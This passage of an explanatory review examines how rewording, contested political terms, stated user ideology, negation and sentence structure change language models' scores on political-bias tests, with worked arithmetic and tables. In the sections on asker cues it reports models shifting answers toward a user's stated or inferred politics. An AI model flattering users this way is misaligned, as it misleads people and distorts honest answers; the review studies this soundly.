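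Mistral 7B shows how misleading percentage changes can be. It moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), a distance of 2.9 points, nearly as far as GPT-3.5. But its published percentage changes are smaller, at 65.6% and 32.4%, because it started further from the centre. Its answers also contradicted each other on fewer statements than GPT-3.5's, 14 of 62.

The two percentages for GPT-3.5 are almost equal, which means the model moved nearly straight outwards from the centre. It may have kept much the same political direction and just answered more firmly or more consistently when told to state an opinion. Mistral moved left and became less libertarian, so firmer answers can't explain its shift.

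Röttger and colleagues point out that these movements are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's map for 2020, which means the website placed the two candidates less than 3 points apart. The quoted positions also seem to be the most distant pair among the ten. In ten draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are about three standard deviations apart on average, so a typical wording probably moved a model by a point or less on each axis. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under all ten wordings.

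### Thousands of parliamentary votes

A much longer questionnaire should be less vulnerable to independent errors. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The models voted for or against each motion, and the researchers calculated how often each model voted with each party. They also fitted a formula that predicts from a party's votes where political scientists place it, then applied the formula to the models' votes.

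For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, they then changed the voting instruction. Small models such as Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B reversed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. Overall, the models still voted most like left-wing and centre-left parties and least like right-conservative ones.

Random reversals in a model's votes need not change which party it resembles more. Suppose a model votes with one party on 70% of the motions and with another on 40%, and rewording reverses a random 10% of its votes. The first figure falls to 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and the second rises to 42%. With 2,701 motions, chance typically moves either figure by only about half a percentage point more. The model looks less partisan, but it still votes more often with the first party. Reversals that mostly go in one direction could change which party it resembles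 more. For example, an instruction that made a model vote "for" more often would bring it closer to parties that support most motions.

This is good evidence for the broad pattern, but it has limits. The researchers describe the positions as nearly unchanged but give no figure for how far they moved. Of the five variants they tested, three swapped the answer labels, one reversed the labels' order and one added detail, while the motions stayed the same. The test is therefore as much about answer format as about wording. One of the label pairs was "favorable" and "detrimental", which, as with the voting-advice statements, isn't quite the same question as "for" or "against".

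### Rewording the statements themselves

Levy Yeyati and colleagues mainly compared languages, but they also ran one of the few tests of how a political score changes when the statements are reworded. They gave the Political Compass Test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, with four runs of each. They paraphrased the statements by translating them into German and back with DeepL, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French.

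Answers to the official and reworded statements were similar, with correlations over the 62 items ranging from 0.79 to 0.97 across models and languages. GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlation in each language. Yet in English, the economic coordinate of four of the five models moved 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. The five models' official English positions span only 1.4 points from left to right, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

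A model's answers to the original and reworded statements can correlate highly even when its score shifts a lot. If a model reverses its answer to one economic statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", its coordinate moves by about 1.1 points. With answers coded from 0 to 3 and a standard deviation of 1, this reversal lowers a perfect correlation over 62 items only to about 0.93. Moving every answer by the same small amount in the same direction would not lower the correlation at all.

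Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran the official and reworded versions in separate sessions, so they don't treat the shifts as pure wording effects. Random variation between runs probably explains little of the shifts, because the standard error of a four-run English average was between 0.12 and 0.35 points. To help identify which models' scores shifted, the table shows how much each published economic difference between languages changed when the reworded statements replaced the official ones.

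| Model | Change in Spanish minus English | Change in French minus English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Mistral Large | +0.2 | −0.2 |

For the first four models both differences fell, and the simplest explanation is that the English score used in both went up. This suggests that Mistral Large was the exception. In official English it was the furthest right of the five, at −4.87. If it hardly moved, even the smallest of the four shifts would have put all three OpenAI models to its right. Mistral Large would then rank near the left end under the paraphrases.

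Rewording also affects the comparison between languages. Only Mistral Large scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English on the economic axis with the official statements, but four of the five models did with the paraphrases. For three of them, much of this new "language effect" may come from the change of wording in English.

The article reports that between four and five of the ten pairs of models swap places in the ranking when the language changes from English to Spanish or French. Those comparisons change the language as well as the wording, so they can't isolate the effect of rewording.

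A second test in the article comes closer to isolating wording. The researchers had DeepL make new Spanish and French translations and compared each with the same English results. Subtracting one set of published differences from the other removes the English scores and leaves the effect of a new translation within one language, though the versions were again run in separate sessions. On average, the new translation moved the economic coordinate by about 0.6 points and the social one by about 0.3, sometimes up and sometimes down. These shifts look like mostly independent errors, and they were smaller on the social axis, which has many lightly weighted items.

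The English shifts all went to the right, which is consistent with a shared error. Translating the statements into German and back may have softened or strengthened a few economic ones, so that several models reacted to the same changes. If so, some of the shift is a sensible response to a different question. Either way, the models still scored left of center. Even a shift of 2.5 points would leave all five at −2.4 or further left.

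### How far the scores moved

Dividing each movement by the 20-point width of the map makes the Political Compass tests easier to compare.

| Test | What changed | Movement as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, two models | Instruction, two distant wordings out of ten | 9% to 13% on each axis |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, four models in English | Statements, translated to German and back | 5% to 12%, economic axis |
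| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, five models in Spanish and French | Statements, new translation | 3% economic, 1% social, on average |

The first row shows extremes and the last shows averages, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks.

The evidence for newer models is less direct. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 18 psychological items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Adding the instruction "You are a philosopher" or "You are an AI agent" left the average scores on all four scales about the same. Instructions like these had a larger effect on a second survey, where the researchers scored each position separately. This contrast is consistent with the idea that overall scores are steadier than single answers, although assigning a model an identity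 isn't the same as rewording a question, and the two surveys ask about different things.

### Whether the answers hang together

A stable total can still describe the answers behind it poorly. Libovický makes this criticism of studies that compare a model with a country's population. Suppose half of a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and the same half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. A model might support each view in half of its runs, but never both in the same run. It would match the population exactly on each question while expressing combinations of views that nobody in the population holds.

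To detect this, he calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across repeated runs for the model. The distance between two tables of correlations is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This distance ranges from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and from 1.1 to 2.1 between models and countries. The Mistral setup that came closest to the average American's answers had a distance of 1.62.

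Libovický concludes that all the models give overly rigid patterns of answers, but his figures better support a weaker claim, that the models' answers correlate with each other differently from people's. The overall strength of the correlations was 2.80 for the Mistral setup and about 1.66 for people, which fits his conclusion. But Llama 3 scored only 0.90 when it answered without writing out its reasoning, so its answers were too loosely connected. Each run was also one long conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

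He varied the prompting and decoding methods but didn't paraphrase the questions, so his results don't show how rewording affects these patterns. But they give a reason to doubt the assumption of independent errors. If a model's answers to different questions rise and fall together from run to run, its wording errors might too, which would make the total less precise than it would be if the errors were independent. Researchers could check this by calculating the same correlations across paraphrases.

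### Which claims tolerate rewording

Rewording usually doesn't change the broad direction of a model's answers if its overall score is further from the centre than rewording is likely to move it. On this evidence, a score of −5 on the Political Compass is safely left of centre, but a score of −1 isn't. A score near zero may come from a moderate model or from one whose answers don't depend on the questions.

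An exact position doesn't survive. Anyone who reports GPT-3.5's economic score as −1.5 or as −3.2 is reporting the instruction along with the model.

Rewording can change a ranking only if it shifts models' scores by different amounts. The four English shifts that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report differ from each other by up to 1.6 points, so a gap smaller than that, measured with a single wording, is weak evidence about which model is further left. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are 0.03 points apart on the economic axis in the official English wording.

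Claims about a single issue are the least reliable, because the error can't average out across items. The parliamentary study can support the claim that a model votes mostly like the Dutch left, but one prompt isn't enough to show that a small model supports a particular motion. A new instruction may reverse that vote while barely changing the model's overall position.

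## Why particular words pull the answer in one direction

Researchers can predict the direction of some wording effects. A contested term is a word or phrase that one side of a dispute favours, such as "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants". When a question contains one, a model's answer tends to move towards that side. For claims about a single issue, this is worse than random variation, because the term shifts the answer the same way every time it appears.

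### How a word comes to carry an answer

Writers who want stricter enforcement probably account for most uses of "illegal immigrants" in a language model's training text, and their conclusions often follow within a few sentences. To predict this text well, the model has to assign those conclusions a higher probability after the term appears. When a survey question contains the term, the model predicts the answer next, so the term likewise raises the probability of the answer those writers would give.

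For a model that predicts perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect:

odds of "agree" with the term = odds of "agree" before the term × p(term | writer agrees) / p(term | writer disagrees)

Suppose supporters of a deportation policy use "illegal immigrants" four times as often as opponents do. If a model would otherwise be evenly split on the policy, the term raises the probability of "agree" from 50% to 80%. If it would otherwise be 95% likely to disagree, the term raises "agree" only from 5% to 17%, and "disagree" remains the most likely answer. We should therefore expect contested terms to reverse answers mostly where a model has no firm position.

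This is a reasonable way to guess who wrote a text but a poor basis for an opinion on the policy, which is the same whatever people call it. Later training on human feedback may strengthen or weaken the habit. The experiments below measure only the change in the answer, so the account of how training produces it remains a hypothesis.

### Spurious correlations between words and answers

A spurious lexical correlation is a learned link between a word and an answer that does not follow from what the question asks. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in tasks that require language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious. Their example is deciding whether a film review is positive. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, so a program can do well by looking for it. But the word can also appear in a sarcastic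 or negated sentence, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole text. They call a task a competency problem if each word, taken alone, leaves all the answers equally likely.

Real collections of text rarely meet that standard. Gardner and colleagues model the problem by imagining someone who draws examples from a perfectly balanced collection but throws away a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining examples with the word, the positive share is:

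p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5, and 91% when r = 0.9. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more text in the same way never removes the bias. Adding more writers helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out. This is a particular problem for political terms, because people on the same side of a dispute share the habit.

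To see whether models pick up such links, Gardner and colleagues tested a version of ALBERT, a small model, that had already been trained on SNLI. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the model a single word and left the rest of the input blank. For each answer, they compared the 50 words most associated with it in the data with the 50 least associated. The most associated words, which included ordinary ones such as "for" and "near", made the answer 8 to 15 percentage points more probable than the least associated words did. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

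Opinion questions don't fit this argument neatly. The claim that "amazing" should accompany positive and negative labels equally often depends on film reviews having correct labels, which opinion questions lack. There is also no reason every word in an opinion question should leave agreement at 50%. A model that consistently opposes torture will reject most proposals that contain the word "torture", and this correlation follows from the content of the questions.

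For opinion questions, researchers can test whether the link between a word and an answer is spurious by comparing two versions of the same item. The link is spurious if changing the word changes the answer while the thing asked about stays the same. This test doesn't require a correct answer, but someone still has to decide whether the two versions ask the same thing.

### Matched questions with opposing terms

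Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues made this comparison in *Framing the Narrative*. They covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though some topics, such as gun control, applied in only one country. They reviewed opposing terms suggested by a language model and produced 115 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second replaces those terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

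Ten models answered every question five times in each of two formats. In one, they chose a point on a five-point agreement scale. In the other, they wrote up to 50 words, and three language models rated each reply on the same scale, with the median as its score. For each topic, the researchers labelled one side "pro" and scored answers so that higher numbers were closer to that side. The shift is the average score for the version with pro-side terms minus the average for the version with the other side's terms.

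The shift averaged 0.74 points across all ten models and both formats. It was positive in all 20 combinations of model and format, and each result stayed statistically significant when the analysis allowed for similar errors within a topic. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, described later, in which users stated their ideology.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, open text | User says "liberal" instead of "conservative" |
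|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | – |

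DeepSeek's multiple-choice shift is nearly ten times Gemini's, so the average of 0.74 describes few of the models well. Gemini is also the only model that shifted more in open text than in multiple choice.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted reversals, where the two versions of a question received answers on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. Reversals occurred in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. Most came from multiple choice, where the rates were 24.0% for open-weight models and 7.3% for closed models, compared with 9.8% and 1.2% in open text.

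Nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed on 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-weight average. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%. With only three closed models, the difference between closed and open-weight models could easily reflect which closed models the researchers chose, rather than a general resistance to loaded words.

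The open-text reversal rates also depend on which model scores the replies. For the open-weight models, the rate was 7.8% with Command A as the only judge and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. The average shifts hardly depended on the judge. The reversal rates probably varied more because a reversal requires a reply's score to cross a threshold, and many replies were close to it.

Chance explains little of this. When Command A answered the same multiple-choice question five times, its answers never crossed the midpoint, but changing the terms moved its average by 1.19 points. In open text, the ten models together reversed in the expected direction on 7.2% of pairs and in the opposite direction on only 0.3%.

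The shift varied almost as much by topic as by model. It was largest for Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28), which has the best-known pair of contested terms. Developers may have trained their models to handle that dispute evenly, or the immigration pairs may have used milder terms than the others. The Ukraine pair, for instance, swaps two strongly loaded phrases at once. Differences between the three countries were very small.

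Compared with ordinary election-survey questions on the same topics, the pro-side versions raised the models' scores by 0.74 points and the opposing versions lowered them by 0.23. These averages also include a separate test of premises, so the match with the earlier 0.74 is a coincidence. The election-survey questions weren't neutral versions of the same items, so some of the difference between the two shifts may come from what those questions asked rather than from a stronger effect of pro-side language.

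The test of premises gave a larger shift, 1.14 points on average, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of particular words. One immigration item claimed that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, while another claimed that immigration lowers wages. A person can believe both. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers reversed the scores for statements from the opposing side, so anyone who agreed with both claims showed a "shift" without changing any view. For the open-weight models, topics where the model agreed with both sides' statements on average accounted for 38% of the measured gap. In the open-text format, the model had to explain how immigration lowers wages, which encourages it to accept the claim.

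### Does the word change the question?

A contested term may change the answer because it changes the question's meaning. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began. Someone who thinks that only victims of unprovoked attacks deserve military help could support aid in one version of the Ukraine question and oppose it in the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their terms can carry different descriptions and assumptions, and claim only that models are sensitive to politically loaded wording.

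Survey researchers found the same problem in people long ago. In the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since the 1970s, respondents say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 2010, one group answered about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor", according to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*. Truthout's *Why People Love Assistance to the Poor but Hate Welfare* reports that in 2014, 58% of white people thought the country spent too much on welfare, but only 16% thought it spent too much on assistance to the poor.

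In the 1980s, Smith found that "welfare" drew less generous answers than "poor" in every context he examined. He also found that "welfare" evoked waste and bureaucracy, which "poor" evoked much less or not at all. This suggests that the two versions measure partly different attitudes. Someone who wants to help the poor but distrusts the agencies that do it can answer the two versions differently without contradiction.

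The label may also change which people respondents have in mind. In *Pilot Study Questions on Welfare/poverty*, Conover and Lowery describe a 1987 experiment that measured sympathy and preferred spending separately for "poor people" and "people on welfare". Not everyone who is poor receives welfare, so the two groups aren't quite the same. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* examines the assumption that the two spending questions refer to the same programmes.

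Other pairs in the survey differ more obviously in content. NORC, which runs the survey, published spending tables in 1998 that list "Halting the Rising Crime Rate" beside "Law Enforcement". The first phrase implies that crime is rising, much as "unprovoked invasion" implies who started a war.

Americans give less generous answers when a question mentions "welfare", so a model that reproduces American public opinion should do the same. Its own stated value on helping the poor would still be uncertain.

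### Does the word reveal who is asking?

A question about "illegal immigrants" may suggest to the model that a conservative is asking. Models tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy and often trace it to training that rewards answers people like. The term would then shift the answer by changing what the model infers about the asker.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show how strongly models can defer to the apparent views of the person asking. They kept the questions the same and changed only a sentence before them, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They measured how often each of six models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 500 Pew questions on which the parties differ most.

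| Sentence before the question | Share of questions closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| Asker is a progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Asker is a conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models assume the asker leans left when there is no introduction. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the person gave no introduction, 87% when the person claimed to be progressive, and 19% when the person claimed to be conservative. When asked to describe the person, the models mostly named a researcher, pollster or academic.

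This evidence fits deference, but the models may instead be treating "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this partly because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six. But a model following an instruction to sound conservative would also move further if it started further left. The 75% figure could also have another explanation, since a model may assume that the asker wants the answer it would give anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that following instructions probably plays some part.

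*Framing the Narrative* includes a biography test in which users described themselves before asking an election-survey question. Saying they were liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points in the eight models with enough usable replies. Race, gender, age and education had much less effect. Models therefore respond strongly to a stated ideology, but it's less clear that they can infer a user's ideology from one contested term.

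Models can infer a user's politics from longer conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that people tended to rate models' guesses about their political views as somewhat or very accurate. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics through small talk in 7,500 conversations with six commercial systems. The systems inferred the users' overall ideology but used it differently. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, xAI's Grok agreed only with conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. All six adapted to the user when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt.

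The table of ten models offers weak evidence that contested terms don't work entirely through deference. If they did, we would expect the models that respond most to a user's ideology to respond most to the terms. But across the eight models with both figures, the correlation between the ideology column and the multiple-choice column is only about 0.2, and Qwen 3.6 27B has the largest response to ideology and the smallest response to terms of any open-weight model. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, and the two tests used different questions.

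Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar split in 13 models. They showed each model a short news item about a policy and added a label describing the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Models that moved further in response to opinions did not necessarily move further in response to labels. Sensitivity to political cues seems to be more than one trait, so a model's response to contested terms should be measured separately.

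### Could the phrase simply be unfamiliar?

"The Ukrainian government" is far more common in English-language text than "the Kiev regime". A model might handle the rarer phrase worse and give answers closer to the middle of the scale. If it already favoured aid to Ukraine, this change would look like a shift towards Russia's side, even though the phrase's political associations had no effect.

Unfamiliar wording can explain why some answers move towards neutral, but it explains full reversals less well, particularly for a model like Command A that gives nearly the same answer every time. It also doesn't apply when both terms are common, as with "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". Still, a model can misread a rare phrase the same way on every run, so consistent answers don't rule out unfamiliarity.

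### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues can't separate these causes with their data, and they don't claim to. They attached the user biographies only to election-survey questions, not to the pairs with contested terms. An experiment that added biographies to those pairs could distinguish the explanations by checking whether the gap between the two terms persists after three changes.

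| Cause of the gap | Both versions give the same definition of the group | Both versions state the asker's politics | A rare but neutral phrase replaces the usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term changes the meaning | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Little change in answers |
| The model defers to the asker | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Little change in answers |
| The phrase is unfamiliar | Gap may shrink | Gap stays | Answers drift or become erratic |
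| The model learned an association | Gap stays | Gap stays | Little change in answers |

The column on the asker's politics is the most informative. If "illegal immigrants" shifts the answer only because it suggests a conservative user, it should have no effect once the user is introduced as a progressive Democrat. If the gap between the terms were 1.0 points without an introduction and 0.2 points with one, deference would account for most of the gap.

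The gap could also shrink because answers reach the end of the scale. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues found that an identity and an opinion together generally moved models less than the sum of their separate effects. To distinguish this from deference, the experiment should include both a liberal and a conservative asker. A limit at the liberal end would shrink the gap only for the liberal asker, while deference should shrink it for both.

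Their method also offers a way to separate the cues. They wrote 900 opinions that didn't mention the user's identity, scanned them all for words that might reveal it, and read 50 by hand. A study of contested terms would need introductions that state the asker's politics without using any of those terms, checked just as carefully.

More than one row of the table could be true at once, and the combination could differ between models. The experiment also wouldn't show which stage of training produced the effect. To find that out, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions of one model from its training.

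### Why one phrasing can't separate the issue from the word

Whatever the cause, a score from one phrasing combines the model's position on the issue with the pull of the words:

score = position on the issue + pull of the term

Suppose a model scores 3.9 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, on a proposal to give "undocumented migrants" access to public healthcare, and 2.9 when the question says "illegal immigrants" instead. Each row below would produce the 3.9, and the last column shows the pull that "illegal immigrants" must have to produce the 2.9.

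| Position on the issue | Pull of "undocumented migrants" | Pull of "illegal immigrants" |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3.4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.9 | +1.0 | 0 |

The first phrasing alone cannot distinguish a model that supports the proposal from one that slightly opposes it but follows the language of the question. Repeating the prompt only makes the 3.9 more precise. Adding the second phrasing shows that the effects of the two terms differ by a full point, but all three rows are still possible. The two scores average 3.4, which is the model's position only if the terms pull equally hard in opposite directions. A neutral term would help check this, if both sides of the dispute accepted one.

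The same problem affects comparisons between models. If opposing terms shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, the multiple-choice results imply that an average contested term shifts DeepSeek V4 Flash's answer by about 0.8 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by about 0.1. Two models with those sensitivities could have the same underlying position and still score about 0.7 points apart on a question that uses one side's term.

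Using several paraphrases doesn't solve the problem if they all keep the contested term. In the invented example below, five wordings of the healthcare item use one term and five use the other, while the rest of the text differs across all ten.

| Term in all five wordings | Average scores | Wording variance |
|---|---|---|
| "illegal immigrants" | 2.4, 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 | 0.007 |
| "undocumented migrants" | 3.5, 3.6, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 0.007 |
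| All ten wordings together | | 0.31 |

A researcher who used only the first five wordings would report very low variance and conclude that the model mildly but firmly opposes the proposal. Using only the other five would give equally low variance but the opposite conclusion. The variance within each set doesn't include the pull that its wordings share, so combining the sets makes the variance more than 40 times as large.

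Strict checks on paraphrases make it more likely that they all share a loaded term. A careful judge will accept "ought to get" for "should receive", but may well reject "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants" because it changes the political slant, so the approved paraphrases all keep the original term. A researcher should check which words all the paraphrases share before treating low wording variance as a sign of a firm position.

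## How negation, sentence structure and narrator change the answer

Rewording can change a question's form while keeping most of its vocabulary, for example by asking what to forbid instead of what to allow, switching from active to passive voice, or describing a quarrel from another person's point of view. Researchers can define such changes precisely and apply the same one to hundreds of items, which is harder to do with loaded words. But some of these changes also alter what is being asked, often less noticeably than a contested term does.

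### Forbidding and not allowing

In survey experiments, more people say that something should not be allowed than say it should be forbidden, even though a law that doesn't allow an act forbids it. This is perhaps because "forbid" sounds harsher. People who are confident of their opinion are less affected by such changes in wording.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation share this asymmetry and four other human response biases. They rewrote 40 Pew questions about allowing or accepting something so that they asked about forbidding it, and drew 50 answers to each version. Their measure was:

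shift = share of "No" to the "allow" version − share of "Yes" to the "forbid" version

The human pattern gives a positive number.

| Models | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base models (7B, 13B, 70B) | −60, −55, −42 |
| Llama 2 chat models (7B, 13B, 70B) | −7, −7, +4 |
| Solar, a Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions | +7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25 |

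Only the base models and GPT-3.5 Turbo have shifts that differ significantly from zero. The base models' large negative shifts probably reflect a preference for option A and have little to do with forbidding. "Yes" was always option A, so a model that always picks A would score −100. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same preference in models from this period.

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears to show the human asymmetry. But scrambling the letters inside words, which doesn't change people's answers, moved the model's answers on the same items by up to 23 points in the opposite direction. Given this sensitivity to spelling, the apparent asymmetry may be unrelated to how people interpret "forbid".

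The questions within the printed pairs are also poor equivalents. In one pair, one question asks whether it is good for American colleges to accept international students, and the other asks whether colleges should be forbidden from doing so. Someone can doubt that it is good and still oppose a ban. Another pair also changes the situation, from advertisers using facial recognition to employers using it to track attendance.

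### Six ways to rebuild a sentence

Huang and colleagues made more controlled changes to their 239 voting-advice statements, using six types of rewrite. Two types reverse the meaning, and those rewrites came with the ProbVAA collection. The other four should preserve the meaning. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to write these under strict rules, then checked them all by hand. Some types of rewrite were not possible for every statement. For example, only 122 statements had a verb that could be replaced with a support-verb phrase, as when "request" becomes "make a request for".

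The four models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how far each rewrite moved their ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Rewrite | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry" | – | – | – | – |
| Support verb | "… make a request for a vaccination certificate …" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
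| Passive | "… should be able to be requested by organizers …" | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| What-cleft | "What the organizers … should be able to request is …" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| It-cleft | "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers …" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Negation | "… should not be able to request …" | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Opposite | "… should be unable to request …" | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

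Rewrites that should preserve the meaning shifted the two Gemma models' ratings by about half a point to a little over one point. Chance explains almost none of these shifts, since two averages of 30 draws would typically differ by 0.1 points or less.

These figures are root mean squares, which give large shifts extra weight. If a model's answers shifted by three points on one statement in ten and not at all on the others, its figure would be 0.95. A value near one therefore doesn't mean the answer to a typical statement shifted by a whole point.

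In every model, the support verb has the smallest effect of the four meaning-preserving rewrites, followed by the passive, the what-cleft and the it-cleft. The risk of changing the meaning increases in roughly the same order. "Make a request for" adds nothing to "request", but "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they should be able to request nothing else. Someone who would also let them accept a negative test could agree with the original and reject the cleft. Clefts are also rarer and clumsier in policy statements, so the models may handle them worse.

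Flip rates were lower than these shifts might suggest. Huang and colleagues counted a flip only if the answers to both versions were clearly outside a neutral band.

| Model | Lowest flip rate for any rewrite | Highest flip rate for any rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 14.3% |

The support verb produced the fewest flips, and the meaning-reversing rewrites produced more than the others. Larger models flipped less often but had fewer clear leanings. Gemma 3 4B leaned clearly on nearly every prompt, while Gemma 3 12B did so on only slightly more than half, so the larger model's flip rate omits many statements on which it was closest to neutral.

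Combining two wording changes usually caused more flips than either alone. When a statement had both a negation and a what-cleft, Qwen3 4B failed to reverse its answer in 48.3% of the pairs with clear leanings, close to the rate expected from guessing. Two meaning-preserving changes together caused at most 1.9% of flips in Gemma 3 12B, but 12.6% to 16.1% in Gemma 3 4B.

### Checking how the negated items were scored

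A model with a steady view that gives a statement a 6 should give its negation about a 2. Before comparing the two ratings, the researcher has to reverse-code the second one, turning the 2 into a 6. The appendix defines wording variance as the average of this quantity over all statements:

(average rating of the original − average rating of the rewrite)² / 2

With reverse-coding, the steady model contributes a variance of (6 − 6)²/2 = 0. Without it, the same correct answers contribute (6 − 2)²/2 = 8, and much of the variance the study attributes to negation would come from models answering correctly. The appendix doesn't mention reverse-coding.

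The results suggest that Huang and colleagues reverse-coded the ratings of negated statements. For negation in Gemma 3 4B, the wording variance is 1.52 and the item variance is 1.48. With two versions per item, the covariance between their ratings is at least the item variance minus half the wording variance, which is 0.72 here. A positive covariance means that the two ratings rise and fall together, as reverse-coded ratings should. Without reverse-coding, it would mean that the model tended to rate a statement and its negation alike, but the flip rates show that it reversed its answer on at least 73% of the clear pairs. The negation results therefore probably do measure the model's failures to reverse its answer when a statement is negated.

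Some of these failures may be reasonable. A person who thinks stadiums should be able to ask for a certificate but village fêtes should not could reject both "organizers should be able to" and "organizers should not be able to". On a rating scale, a 5 for one statement also doesn't have to mean a 3 for the other.

### Copying a model's internal state

To find where these shifts happen inside the models, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and computes the next one partly from the activations of earlier tokens. The probabilities of the answer come from the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. The method works as follows:

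1. Run the model on the original statement and save the activations.
2. Run it on the rewrite, but at one chosen layer replace the last token's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how close the answer distribution is to the original one.

The last step uses the Wasserstein distance, W:

restoration = 1 − W(original, patched) / W(original, rewrite)

If a rewrite moves the answers by 2 steps and patching reduces the gap to 0.5 steps, restoration is 0.75. A negative value means patching made the gap larger.

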